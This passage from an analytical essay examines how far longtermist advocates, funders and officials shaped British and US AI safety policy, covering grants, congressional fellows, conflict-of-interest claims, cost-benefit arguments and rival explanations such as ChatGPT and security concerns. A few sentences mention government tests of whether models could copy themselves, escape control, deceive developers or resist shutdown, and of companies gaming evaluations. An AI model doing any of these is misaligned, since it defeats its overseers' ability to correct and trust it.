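Jade Leung has since risen furthest in government. She completed an Oxford doctorate on AI governance in 2019. She helped to found and lead the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began inside the Future of Humanity Institute (GovAI, *Jade Leung*). UKTN (2025), a technology news site, reports that she ran its research and partnerships for almost three years before joining OpenAI in 2021. While contributing to *Future Proof*, she was an adviser to OpenAI and a board member of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which published it. She rose to governance lead at OpenAI,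 joined the British taskforce in October 2023, and became chief technology officer of the institute that replaced it.

On 15 August 2025, Keir Starmer's government also made her the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She reported directly to him and to the technology secretary, and split her time between Downing Street and AISI. Her predecessor, Matt Clifford, called her "a major upgrade on the last AI adviser". The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 23 September, announced that she would give up both full-time posts at the end of the month for personal reasons. She would become Vice-Chair of AISI and Security Advisor to the government's AI Taskforce (a different body from the one Ian Hogarth led in 2023), and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

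Leung has therefore worked under one Conservative prime minister and two Labour ones. Her work also went well beyond extreme risks. In thanking her, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with building up AISI, with an AI agreement between Britain and Ukraine, and with setting up AI Growth Zones, where the government encourages companies to build data centres.

Jade Leung's career connects the government to a longtermist think tank and to OpenAI, whose models AISI tests. Neither connection establishes what she believes. Her profile on the OECD's AI website mentions that she was advising startups that "aim to improve the long-term future". That phrase is close to the language of longtermism, but it describes the startups' aims and doesn't establish whether she accepts the ethical view.

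Jess Whittlestone has worked on AI policy mainly from universities and think tanks. Early in her career, at the Behavioural Insights Team, she advised departments on their use of data and evidence. She contributed to *Future Proof* from Cambridge and later became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, according to GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone*. TIME's profile placed her in neither of the usual camps, people who distrust AI companies and doubt the technology's power, and people who trust the companies and expect AI to transform the world. It also reported her concern that many people in AI safety work for the industry and so have conflicts of interest.

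Markus Anderljung handled policy engagement for GovAI in 2021 and still writes about how Britain should regulate the most advanced AI. He, Leung and Whittlestone helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper about managing the dangers of the most capable models. Ministers named the taskforce "Frontier AI" that September. AI companies were also using the phrase, so the name alone doesn't show where the government got it.

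### Officials with other backgrounds

Many of the people who ran the policy came from outside longtermism. Hogarth and Clifford were technology investors. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, is a former political adviser and entrepreneur with no publicly known commitment to longtermism. Nate Burnikell, its chief strategy officer, is a civil servant who had worked on the Covid-19 response, supply chains and the Homes for Ukraine scheme, which found British hosts for refugees. According to his official biography, he was head of safety in the taskforce before it became AISI.

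De Zoete and Burnikell, a former political adviser and a career civil servant, signed the November 2026 letter to Andy Burnham about losing control of AI. No official document from a British agency has come closer to Ord's fear. The two may well have learned from colleagues with longtermist connections, but nobody could have predicted from a list of AISI's longtermist contacts which of its leaders would write the letter.

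Rishi Sunak influenced the events of 2023 more than any adviser did. The committee that vets former ministers' new jobs called him "the driving force" behind the Bletchley summit in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. It was reviewing the senior adviser job he took after leaving office at Anthropic, one of the companies he had invited to the summit.

### Grants to policy organisations

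Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, publishes many of its grants, so the money is easier to trace than people's beliefs.

| Recipient | Sum | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | £4 million over three years, plus up to £3 million in matching funds | August 2024 | General support |
| GovAI | $13.0 million in ten grants | 2020 to February 2025 | Mostly general support |
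| GovAI | $2.8 million | June 2025 | Research and training |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (a think tank) | $11.5 million over two years | April 2025 | General support |
| RAND (a research institute) | $6 million | After July 2024 | Its president's choice |
| National Science Foundation (US) | $5 million | Programme opened in February 2023 | AI safety research |

According to Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support*, the £4 million was for the think tank's overall work, with no conditions about particular policies. The promise to match other donations pound for pound could bring the total to £7 million. The grant came more than three years after *Future Proof* and nine months after the Bletchley summit, so it can't have paid for the advocacy before either. The think tank's early money came largely from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another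 supporter of work on existential risk, which had given more than $2.8 million by June 2022. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund had given $100,000.

GovAI grew on this kind of money. Open Philanthropy's database lists one grant of $450,000 for 2020 and one of $3 million for 2023. About three-quarters of the $13.0 million was general support, and the rest included $50,532 for a workshop on computing power and $19,200 for a research assistant. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* describes the later $2.8 million as partly for training people who want to enter the field. A donor who pays for training may affect policy for decades, because research assistants can later become officials, as Leung did.

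The largest single sum in the table is the $11.5 million in Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to use its $6 million grant, and he gave it to RAND's centre for technology and security policy. Open Philanthropy also gave $5.4 million to an AI governance programme at Oxford University, according to its grants list.

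Some of the recipients have no particular connection with longtermism. The Tony Blair Institute, which the former Prime Minister set up, advises governments on many subjects. Open Philanthropy recommended $636,000 over two years for its policy papers, meetings and briefings on AI governance. Another such recipient is the National Science Foundation, where the donors' $5 million was about a quarter of the $20 million research programme. Each grant gives a donor with longtermist priorities some say over which work happens, without making the recipient a longtermist organisation.

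AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises the scale of this funding, arguing that longtermism and effective altruism have "outsized resources" because their ideas suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. AlgorithmWatch is a civil-society group that studies the effects of automated decisions, and it also takes long-term risks seriously. The funding is large for a small field but small beside corporate lobbying. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the US government in 2022 alone. All the listed grants to GovAI from 2020 to mid-2025 total $15.8 million, less than a quarter of that. However, the companies were lobbying on every subject that affected them, while GovAI works only on AI.

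### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to help him write AI legislation, and each of the three had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers. Other fellows worked in the defence, homeland security and state departments.

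The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay people to work temporarily in the federal government. Congressional offices have small staffs and few technical experts, so a free specialist is attractive to a senator writing a law about AI. But the office's expertise then depends on whoever chose and paid the specialist.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, ran the main fellowship. According to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, its purpose is to supply government with people who understand new technology, after lawmakers had struggled to keep up with social media. It trains fellows and helps to place them for one or two years. Open Philanthropy was its first funder and had also backed OpenAI early on. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends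 Horizon to donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Supporters can present this as proof that the training works, while critics can say it shows that a temporary placement gives a donor's chosen candidates a lasting presence in government.

Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked. It also suggested that they were steering Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain AI companies now. Lazzaro described the fellows as "directly influencing AI policy" but did not identify any clause they wrote or rule they stopped. Blumenthal's proposal also fits that suggestion poorly, because a licensing system would restrain AI companies. Large companies might still have gained from it, since they could afford a licence more easily than small ones.

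According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Matheny told RAND staff in October 2023 that their analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action on AI. Matheny was in a position to know, but as head of RAND he also had reason to tell his staff that their work mattered. He had also sat on Horizon's advisory board. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. His objection holds even if every fellow gives honest advice, because outsiders have no way to check.

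### The investigation of the British taskforce

The Citizens, a British non-profit that does journalism on technology and democracy, examined the Frontier AI Taskforce shortly before the Bletchley summit. It concluded that the group was "riddled with conflicts of interest" and blamed the combined influence of large technology companies and effective altruism for the summit's interest in extreme dangers. The Citizens examined four people, and its findings about them differ a good deal:

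| Person | Links to effective altruist funders | Links to technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy | Worked at OpenAI until 2021 |
| David Krueger | About $2.3 million in grants | None reported |
| Matt Clifford | None reported | DeepMind's founders invested in his company |
| Yoshua Bengio | A $2.4 million grant to his institute | $10 million from Google to his institute |

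The findings about Christiano are the most specific. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI. Christiano was then working for OpenAI, advising Open Philanthropy on technical questions, and living in the same house as Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy had disclosed these relationships, and The Citizens cited the disclosure. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had co-founded and which was now one of the taskforce's partners. The Citizens reported that Christiano had also written in support of effective altruism. It could not establish whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which was the most important question because the taskforce expected early access to OpenAI's models.

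Krueger's $2.3 million came from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two smaller funds. He had also helped find the $2.4 million grant for Bengio's institute and worked as a freelance mentor for 80,000 Hours. The published version of the investigation, Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, described the $2.3 million as money he had "personally received". This may mislead readers, because research grants usually pay for students, staff and computing, and neither article explained what these grants were for.

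Clifford's and Bengio's connections had little to do with longtermism. Clifford was on leave from Entrepreneur First, an investment company that had raised £130 million the year before from backers including the DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google had given Bengio's institute, Mila, $10 million in three grants since 2016. These facts support a separate concern about industry influence. That influence might push policy in a different direction, because technology companies want to sell AI, while several of the people The Citizens named wanted governments to be more afraid of it.

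The Citizens ended each profile with questions, such as why ministers had not chosen researchers "with a different outlook". It did not show that any of the four people profiled changed a decision. It also did not discuss the intelligence and national security officials on the same advisory board, whose presence could equally explain the board's interest in severe threats.

Byline Times printed no replies from the four men. It asked the technology department, which ran the taskforce, about Christiano's finances and how its conflict-of-interest rules worked in practice, but the department did not respond. The taskforce had promised in its first progress report that all appointments would follow the department's policy on conflicts of interest. Ministers had also said publicly that Hogarth had a duty to address conflicts, including perceived ones.

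That official standard supports part of the critics' case. If perceived conflicts matter, the public should be able to see every board member's interests, and the critics could ask for disclosure without proving that anyone had given bad advice. Their larger claim, that these interests explained the government's worry about extreme risks, needed much stronger evidence than a list of jobs and grants.

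### The reasons governments gave

Official texts often discuss subjects that longtermists care about without using longtermist arguments. In 2021 the British government said it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AI seriously. It used "long-term" to describe when the danger might arrive, and did not make the longtermist claim about whose interests count and how much.

Two weeks before the summit, Sunak was urging other countries to describe AI in the Bletchley Declaration as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. The final text contained a close version of that phrase. The phrase gives no special weight to people who don't yet exist, since a catastrophe also harms those who live through it. Clifford later told a Commons committee, in evidence published by the UK Parliament,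 that the summit had also treated bias and electoral interference as safety issues. He disliked calling only these risks "short-term", because 2024 was close and "we should think of all these things as short term".

Other official texts give reasons even further from longtermism, all concerning people alive now or, at most, their children. Ministers wanted Leung to help Britain benefit from AI and prepare for its effects, with economic growth as a central aim, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). Britain and the United States both stressed national security when they renamed their institutes. The EU bases its rules on health, safety and fundamental rights.

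The longtermists who lobbied the British government gave similar reasons. In *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues offered ministers "an insurance policy for Britain" and compared its cost with the more than £300 billion that Covid-19 had cost in 2020. Baroness Neville-Jones, one of their endorsers, called the proposals "a financial no-brainer". *Future Proof* defined existential risk and repeated Ord's estimate of one in six, but it described those who might suffer as "our children and grandchildren", as Sunak did two years later. The request that depended most on the interests of future people was for the Treasury to discount distant benefits less heavily, and the government did not agree to it.

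### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) argues that governments don't need longtermism to justify spending on catastrophe prevention, because the United States should spend far more on it even if future generations do not matter at all. The paper uses cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. Both Shulman and Thornley are philosophers sympathetic to longtermism. Carl Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

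They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next hundred years they take Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. (Ord's much lower figure of 1 in 1,000 was for a nuclear war from which humanity would never recover.) If the three dangers are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 0.17, or 17%.

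Spread evenly over the century, that risk is about 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, which is under nine billion, so an average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one during the next ten years. Shulman and Thornley note that this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then consider a ten-year programme that would cost less than $400 billion and assume that it would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%. For the 330 million people of the United States, that saves an expected 181,500 lives. American agencies infer the value of a life saved from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure for 2021 was about $7 million:

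181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion.

Because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade, they discount it at 7% a year, the highest rate that the government's guidance required:

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

The benefit is more than 1.5 times the $400 billion cost. Americans already alive would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, and the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, still more than the cost. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%), the benefit is over twenty times the cost.

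#### How much of this applies to AI

AI is a small part of the programme. Of the $319.6 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and about $300 billion is for biosecurity, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network to detect new pathogens in waste water. The headline result is therefore mainly a case for spending on pandemic preparedness.

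They can also defend the pandemic spending without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, the annual risk is 1%, and lowering it by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the programme would cost. No past AI disaster could support a similar calculation.

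The AI part can still be tested separately. On their cautious assumptions, lowering the risk by 0.1 points is worth $646 billion, so $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk by:

0.1 × ($10 billion ÷ $646 billion) = 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000.

Ord's 10% for the century is about 1% for a decade, so the $10 billion would have to remove only about one part in 700 of the danger. Someone who thinks Ord's estimate is ten times too high could still support the spending if it removed one part in 70. If the estimate is a hundred times too high, the spending would have to remove about one part in seven, and a sceptic could reasonably doubt that it would.

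The argument has weaknesses. The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, which Shulman and Thornley defend by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like this one and accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. If the true reduction were 0.06 points or less, the whole programme would fail the test on their cautious figures. They also treat Ord's 10% for AI as a chance of mass death, but his definition includes a permanent loss of human control that leaves most people alive, so some of that 10% may not belong in a calculation of lives saved.

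The result also depends on the value placed on life. When Shulman and Thornley use a method from health economics and value each healthy year of life at $100,000, the benefit falls to $412 billion, barely above the cost ceiling. At $50,000, a figure American researchers often use, the benefit would halve and the full programme would fail the cost-benefit test, though they believe many of its parts would still pass.

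Current spending is so low that the case for more doesn't depend on these figures being exact. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion works out at $1 billion a year, while Congress gave the US AI Safety Institute at most $10 million for 2024, one per cent of that. A smaller country gains less from the same reduction in risk because it has fewer people to protect. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost, since a measure too expensive for one country can be worthwhile for a group.

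### When is a policy longtermist?

Shulman and Thornley think acting on one well-known longtermist argument would require too much of a democracy. The argument is that human extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future people from living good lives. A government that acted on this could justify very large sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. For example, it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents had trained to rebuild civilisation, but voters would soon remove it from office.

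Longtermists can avoid that result by accepting limits on what a government may take from people, and Ord himself asked for far less in *The Precipice*. He wanted the world to spend at least a hundred times as much on existential risk, which received less than 0.001% of world income, and perhaps eventually to spend 1%. But he did not derive the 1% figure from the value of future lives. With cost-benefit analysis, a treasury at least has a rule for when to stop spending.

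Shulman and Thornley also argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk almost as much as a fully longtermist one. The best measures, such as AI safety research and the detection of new diseases, pass the cost-benefit test, and each further measure tends to achieve less because earlier ones have removed part of the danger. The test would leave out "pure longtermist goods", which do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge where a few survivors could outlast a catastrophe and start again. They would let voters decide whether to fund such goods. If Americans were willing to pay $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

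A policy is longtermist in its reasons if it is worth its cost only when we give great weight to people who may never exist. A refuge would probably qualify. AISI, the Alignment Project and the EU's rules for advanced models would not, because anyone who thinks the dangers are real and fairly near can support them for the sake of people already alive. Critics who call these policies longtermist can be right about who proposed or funded them, but they are wrong if they mean that the policies make sense only to longtermists.

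The same argument makes it harder to find longtermist influence by reading official documents. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to recommend to governments, in private as well as in public, only policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus whatever else voters will pay for on moral grounds. A longtermist who did this would write about national security, lives saved and value for money, just as an adviser who had never heard of longtermism would.

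## Other explanations for the change in policy

Longtermists gave ministers much the same reasons as everyone else, so the wording of official documents can't show whose advice a government took. Another way to judge their influence is to ask what would have happened without it. If nobody had written *The Precipice* or *Future Proof*, ChatGPT would probably still have appeared in November 2022, weeks after Rishi Sunak became Prime Minister, and the British government would almost certainly have had plans for AI in 2023. It is less clear that the government would have spent money on testing models for extreme dangers, which is the change that needs explaining.

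### How process tracing works

Political scientists often use process tracing for questions like this. They take a single event, set out the rival explanations and look for evidence that fits some of them better than others. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, which differ in whether failing rules out an explanation and whether passing confirms it. The examples here concern the claim that an adviser caused a minister's decision.

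| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly stronger | Slightly weaker | The adviser and the minister met that month |
| Hoop | Still possible | Ruled out | The adviser made the proposal before the minister decided |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker | The minister's notes repeat an unusual figure from the proposal |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and its rivals ruled out | Ruled out | A full record of the advice the minister received and acted on |

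Collier warns against using these labels rigidly, and in a 2019 addendum he recommends newer methods that treat the strength of evidence as a matter of degree. These methods use Bayes' rule. A researcher starts with the odds that an explanation is true, then multiplies them by how many times more likely the evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false.

Suppose someone thinks it an even bet that longtermists shaped the British taskforce's list of dangers. Ministers' worry about AI in mid-2023 is weak evidence, because it was likely either way. If its probability was 95% with longtermist influence and 85% without, the even bet becomes a 53% chance. Tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape human control are more informative. If their probability was 90% with longtermist influence and 30% without:

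1 × (0.90 ÷ 0.30) = 3, or odds of three to one, which is a 75% chance.

These probabilities are invented, but they show why evidence that every explanation predicts is worth so little.

Collier's addendum also stresses that rival explanations need not exclude each other. Two causes may each contribute, or one may work through another.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

British politicians had talked about dangerous AI for years without spending much to address it. In September 2019, six months before Ord's book came out, Boris Johnson asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". Ritchie and colleagues write in their history of British AI policy that no policy immediately followed. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users by early 2023, and by April ministers had announced £100 million for a taskforce.

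The timing fits this explanation, and so does testimony from people close to government. The former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague wrote in *A New National Purpose*, their June 2023 plan for British AI, that official advisers had overlooked large language models until ChatGPT was headline news. They wanted to replace those advisers, so they had a reason to be harsh. But their complaint is consistent with what Ian Hogarth found when he took over the taskforce that month, which was that the department had one specialist in frontier AI.

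ChatGPT explains why British ministers paid attention to AI better than it explains the policies they then adopted. In March 2023 they wrote that specific regulation of foundation models would be "premature", and in April they wanted to build and buy such models. Other governments responded to the same products differently. In May, G7 leaders meeting in Hiroshima started talks on generative AI and suggested copyright, transparency and disinformation as subjects. Blair and Hague noted that China was quick to pass laws that kept tight state control over what AI systems produce. Something else must have led Britain to focus on extreme dangers from AI between late April and mid-June.

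### Warnings from AI scientists

Geoffrey Hinton, the British scientist whose work helped start the deep learning boom, left Google in early May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He and Yoshua Bengio signed the extinction statement published on 30 May. On 12 June Sunak told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of extreme risks. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor, wrote on the media law blog Inforrm that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" the Prime Minister into action.

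The choice of Hogarth also suggests that ministers wanted more than better chatbots for public services. Ritchie and colleagues note that he had signed the March letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, and had written that "we are not powerless to slow down this race" between developers.

The dates cast doubt on one account of the scientists' influence. Two people with knowledge of Sunak's meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that he asked the executives why they had signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the meeting was on 24 May, six days before the Center for AI Safety published the statement. Sunak may have heard about it while the organisers were collecting signatures, or the sources may have merged two conversations. The UK government recorded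 that day that the meeting covered existential threats, but it is unclear what prompted the discussion.

The scientists' warnings also weren't independent of longtermist advocacy. The organisers of the March letter and the May statement both work on existential risk, and one of them, the Center for AI Safety, had received money from Open Philanthropy. Hinton and Bengio owed their authority to decades of research, not to longtermist donors. But the organisers of the May statement put the worries of many separate people into one sentence that a prime minister could read aloud. Some longtermist influence therefore probably reached Sunak through the scientists.

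### What the companies wanted

By Sunak's own account, the companies played a leading part. In an interview that The Star carried in May 2026, he recalled the three executives telling him that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected, with serious consequences for jobs, government and national security. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the executives suggested that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one about two weeks later. A Lords committee had first raised the idea in 2018.

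This is the most direct evidence for any of the causes, since it comes partly from Sunak, who made the decision. But the witnesses in TIME remembered the meeting differently. They said the conversation began with economic opportunities, and Sunak then surprised his visitors by asking about risks. If they are right, something or someone else had already made him worried before the executives arrived, and the meeting confirmed his concern.

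Critics have suggested two motives for the companies. One is that established firms welcome regulation because smaller rivals can't afford it. Firms with that motive would seek licensing requirements, and Britain introduced none. The other, which The Citizens (2023) put forward, is that talk of distant dangers draws attention away from present ones. The summit's agenda fits that explanation, but sincere worry would explain it equally well.

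The companies may have helped to start Britain's testing programme, but their power is clearer in the negotiations over access, where they certainly limited it. British officials first asked for the weights of the most advanced models, the numbers a system learns in training, which anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted that they should never have made it, TIME reported. They agreed instead to test models on the companies' own computers. The companies promised not to log the tests or require testers to identify themselves, since a company that could watch a test might train its model to pass.

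Longtermist ideas had reached some of these companies long before 2023. In 2014, Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines that surpass people. Ritchie and colleagues include OpenAI's founding the following year among the events of a period when such warnings were spreading. Part of what the executives told Sunak may therefore go back to Bostrom. That would show that longtermist ideas influenced the industry, but not that advocates influenced the government.

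### Britain's ambitions and Sunak's own

British governments had wanted to lead the world on AI governance since well before ChatGPT. Theresa May's government promised in 2017 to lead in the "safe and ethical use" of AI. Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, links Britain's prominent role to an International Technology Strategy that Sunak's government published in 2023. The official record of the May meeting described the country as "well placed to lead" international discussion of AI safety.

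Brexit had given ministers a reason to show that Britain could do something the EU could not, and Gill thought they would want to show off a flexible alternative to the EU's rules. He also suspected that Sunak was thinking about his legacy and perhaps a later career in Silicon Valley. Sunak already had extensive connections there, and he needed new sources of growth for a weak economy. His predecessor, Liz Truss, lasted 49 days and never carried out a plan for AI regulation. If she had stayed in office, ChatGPT would have been released under a prime minister with a less obvious interest in the subject, though nobody can know what she would have done.

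National ambition explains why there was a summit and why Britain held it. It also helps explain the invitation to China, which some Conservative MPs opposed. Sunak's advisers thought an agreement would mean much less without China, and China's presence also made Britain look more important. But ambition doesn't explain the choice of subject. The Lords committee that proposed a global summit wanted one on ethics and dismissed superintelligence as a distraction from more mundane risks. France later gained plenty of attention from a summit largely about investment.

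Sunak's personal interest probably affected when the policy changed more than whether the change lasted. Labour criticised him in 2023 for not regulating enough, and after winning the 2024 election it kept his institute.

### Security officials

People who worked in intelligence and cyber defence had their own reasons to want government testing. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day at Bletchley and described three camps there in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. The "doomers" expected AI to threaten humanity's survival, while the optimists, including Meta's representatives, saw few serious dangers. Martin put himself among the "securo-pragmatists", who think of AI as a set of useful technologies with separate, manageable problems, such as disinformation, larger cyberattacks and easier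 access to biological weapons.

Martin wrote that fear of extinction dominated some of the discussions "but by no means all". His account is the best support for doubting that longtermists controlled the summit. He supported the summit without sharing their main worry, extinction, and feared that too much attention to it would do harm. He argued that governments had once prepared for a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, while criminals exploited ordinary software flaws. Martin favoured making developers design secure systems and holding them liable when they don't, a policy that doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence.

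The institute's leaders, Ilott and Leung, also cited security in explaining its origins. In *Our First Year*, they wrote that the government launched the institute in response to a warning from the national cyber agency that AI would increase the number and impact of cyberattacks, and a call from Hassabis to take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. But the agency published that warning in January 2024, after the institute had opened, and Hassabis made his comparison in October 2023, months after Sunak had announced the summit. Officials may have heard similar advice in private earlier, but these public statements came too late to explain the change in May and June.

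Security concerns explain later choices better, including having intelligence officials on the taskforce's advisory board from September 2023 and renaming the institute in 2025. They also explain why testers studied terrorism and hacking. In his evidence to the UK Parliament, Matt Clifford gave the example of AI helping a terrorist when he described catastrophic risks. Security concerns don't explain as well why the taskforce also studied whether a model might deceive its developers or keep running against their wishes. Those questions came mainly from AI alignment researchers, many of whom had longtermist funding.

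### The Tony Blair Institute's Sentinel

The closest published plan for a British testing body came from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank with no founding link to longtermism. Blair and Hague put their names to the plan, which Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023) wrote. They proposed a national laboratory with the provisional name Sentinel, which would have three jobs:

- to find ways of examining, controlling and containing the most advanced systems, while working out how to regulate them;
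- to keep the government's knowledge close to the cutting edge and, if necessary, help to coordinate a slowdown;
- to fund kinds of AI that people could understand and control more easily than language models.

Blair and Hague argued that regulators can't write fixed rules for AI systems while developers are still discovering what those systems can do. They therefore wanted to combine research and regulation, with Sentinel as the "brain" of a future British regulator and eventually an international one. They compared Sentinel with CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries share, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Companies might share their models voluntarily at first. Later, the law could require large developers to join and to pass Sentinel's tests before supplying their strongest systems to member governments.

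A leader from a top AI laboratory would run Sentinel with unusual freedom over pay, hiring and partnerships. Blair and Hague noted that DeepMind had been spending about £1 billion a year. They thought the government should not fund such a laboratory unless it provided enough money for the work to matter globally. They also wanted to wind down the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, which they said had failed to keep Britain at the front of the field.

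Britain's AI Safety Institute has much in common with this plan. It tests the most advanced models and recruits from companies. Some of its staff call their time there a "tour of duty", Blair and Hague's name for a scheme to bring industry experts into government, but the phrase is common in American government, so it is weak evidence that the institute drew on their plan. The institute also lacks the parts of Sentinel that would have forced companies to cooperate, and its budget of about £66 million for 2025–26 is a fraction of the sum Blair and Hague used as a guide.

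The published plan cannot have caused the original change, because it came out on 13 June 2023, after Sunak had announced the summit and a day after he had described the £100 million as money for safety. It could still have influenced the permanent institute he launched that November. The taskforce's design also had another source, since Clifford helped to draw it up in spring 2023, according to TIME. Blair and Hague advised that the taskforce's head should report to the Prime Minister, but ministers had already announced this in April.

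Private conversations may have come earlier. James Phillips, who helped write the plan, had been a special adviser on science and technology in Downing Street. In The Spectator, he later suggested a cap on the computing power used to train models and "kill switches" for dangerous ones. His former job gave him a route into government, but it doesn't show that anyone followed his advice in May.

The Tony Blair Institute also consulted longtermists. Blair and Hague listed existential danger among AI's risks and thanked Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Martin Rees. They also thanked three people at DeepMind and three at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. The acknowledgements don't identify who suggested Sentinel, though they show how hard it is to find a British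 adviser on advanced AI in 2023 who had never consulted a longtermist.

### How Ord's other requests fared

*The Precipice* also made requests unrelated to AI, which offer a rough comparison. If the book's advocacy were powerful, some of those requests should have succeeded too.

Ord recommended that the United States and Russia renew New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. They extended it for five years on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have expired. Joe Biden had promised an extension during his election campaign, and arms-control experts had been asking for one for years, so Ord's recommendation almost certainly played no part in the decision. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

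The request for a much bigger budget and stronger powers for the Biological Weapons Convention had almost no effect. In December 2022, after a pandemic that had killed millions of people, member states agreed to add one post to its tiny staff. Talks on strengthening the treaty ended without agreement two years later.

The screening of synthetic DNA made more progress. Companies make DNA to order, and Ord wanted every order checked for dangerous pathogens. In October 2023 Biden ordered new screening rules for buyers with federal research funding. He did so in his executive order on AI, because officials feared that AI would make it easier to design a pathogen. Officials published the rules in April 2024, but in May 2025 Donald Trump told officials to revise or replace them. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. Specialists had discussed this biosecurity proposal for years, and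 it advanced when politicians became worried about AI.

Differences in funding don't explain why AI did better than biosecurity. 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruist donors were giving about as much to biosecurity as to AI around 2020. A shock wasn't enough either, since Covid-19 did far more damage than ChatGPT, and the Biological Weapons Convention still had hardly any money afterwards.

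AI probably fared better mostly because of practical differences unrelated to the book. More than 180 states belong to the Convention, and it makes decisions by consensus, so a few can block reform. Britain could open an AI testing institute on its own. No established agency was already responsible for frontier AI, and the companies were willing to cooperate on terms they could accept. Ord's requests on AI were also much easier to satisfy, because he attached no budget or powers to them.

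### Institutes in countries with few longtermists

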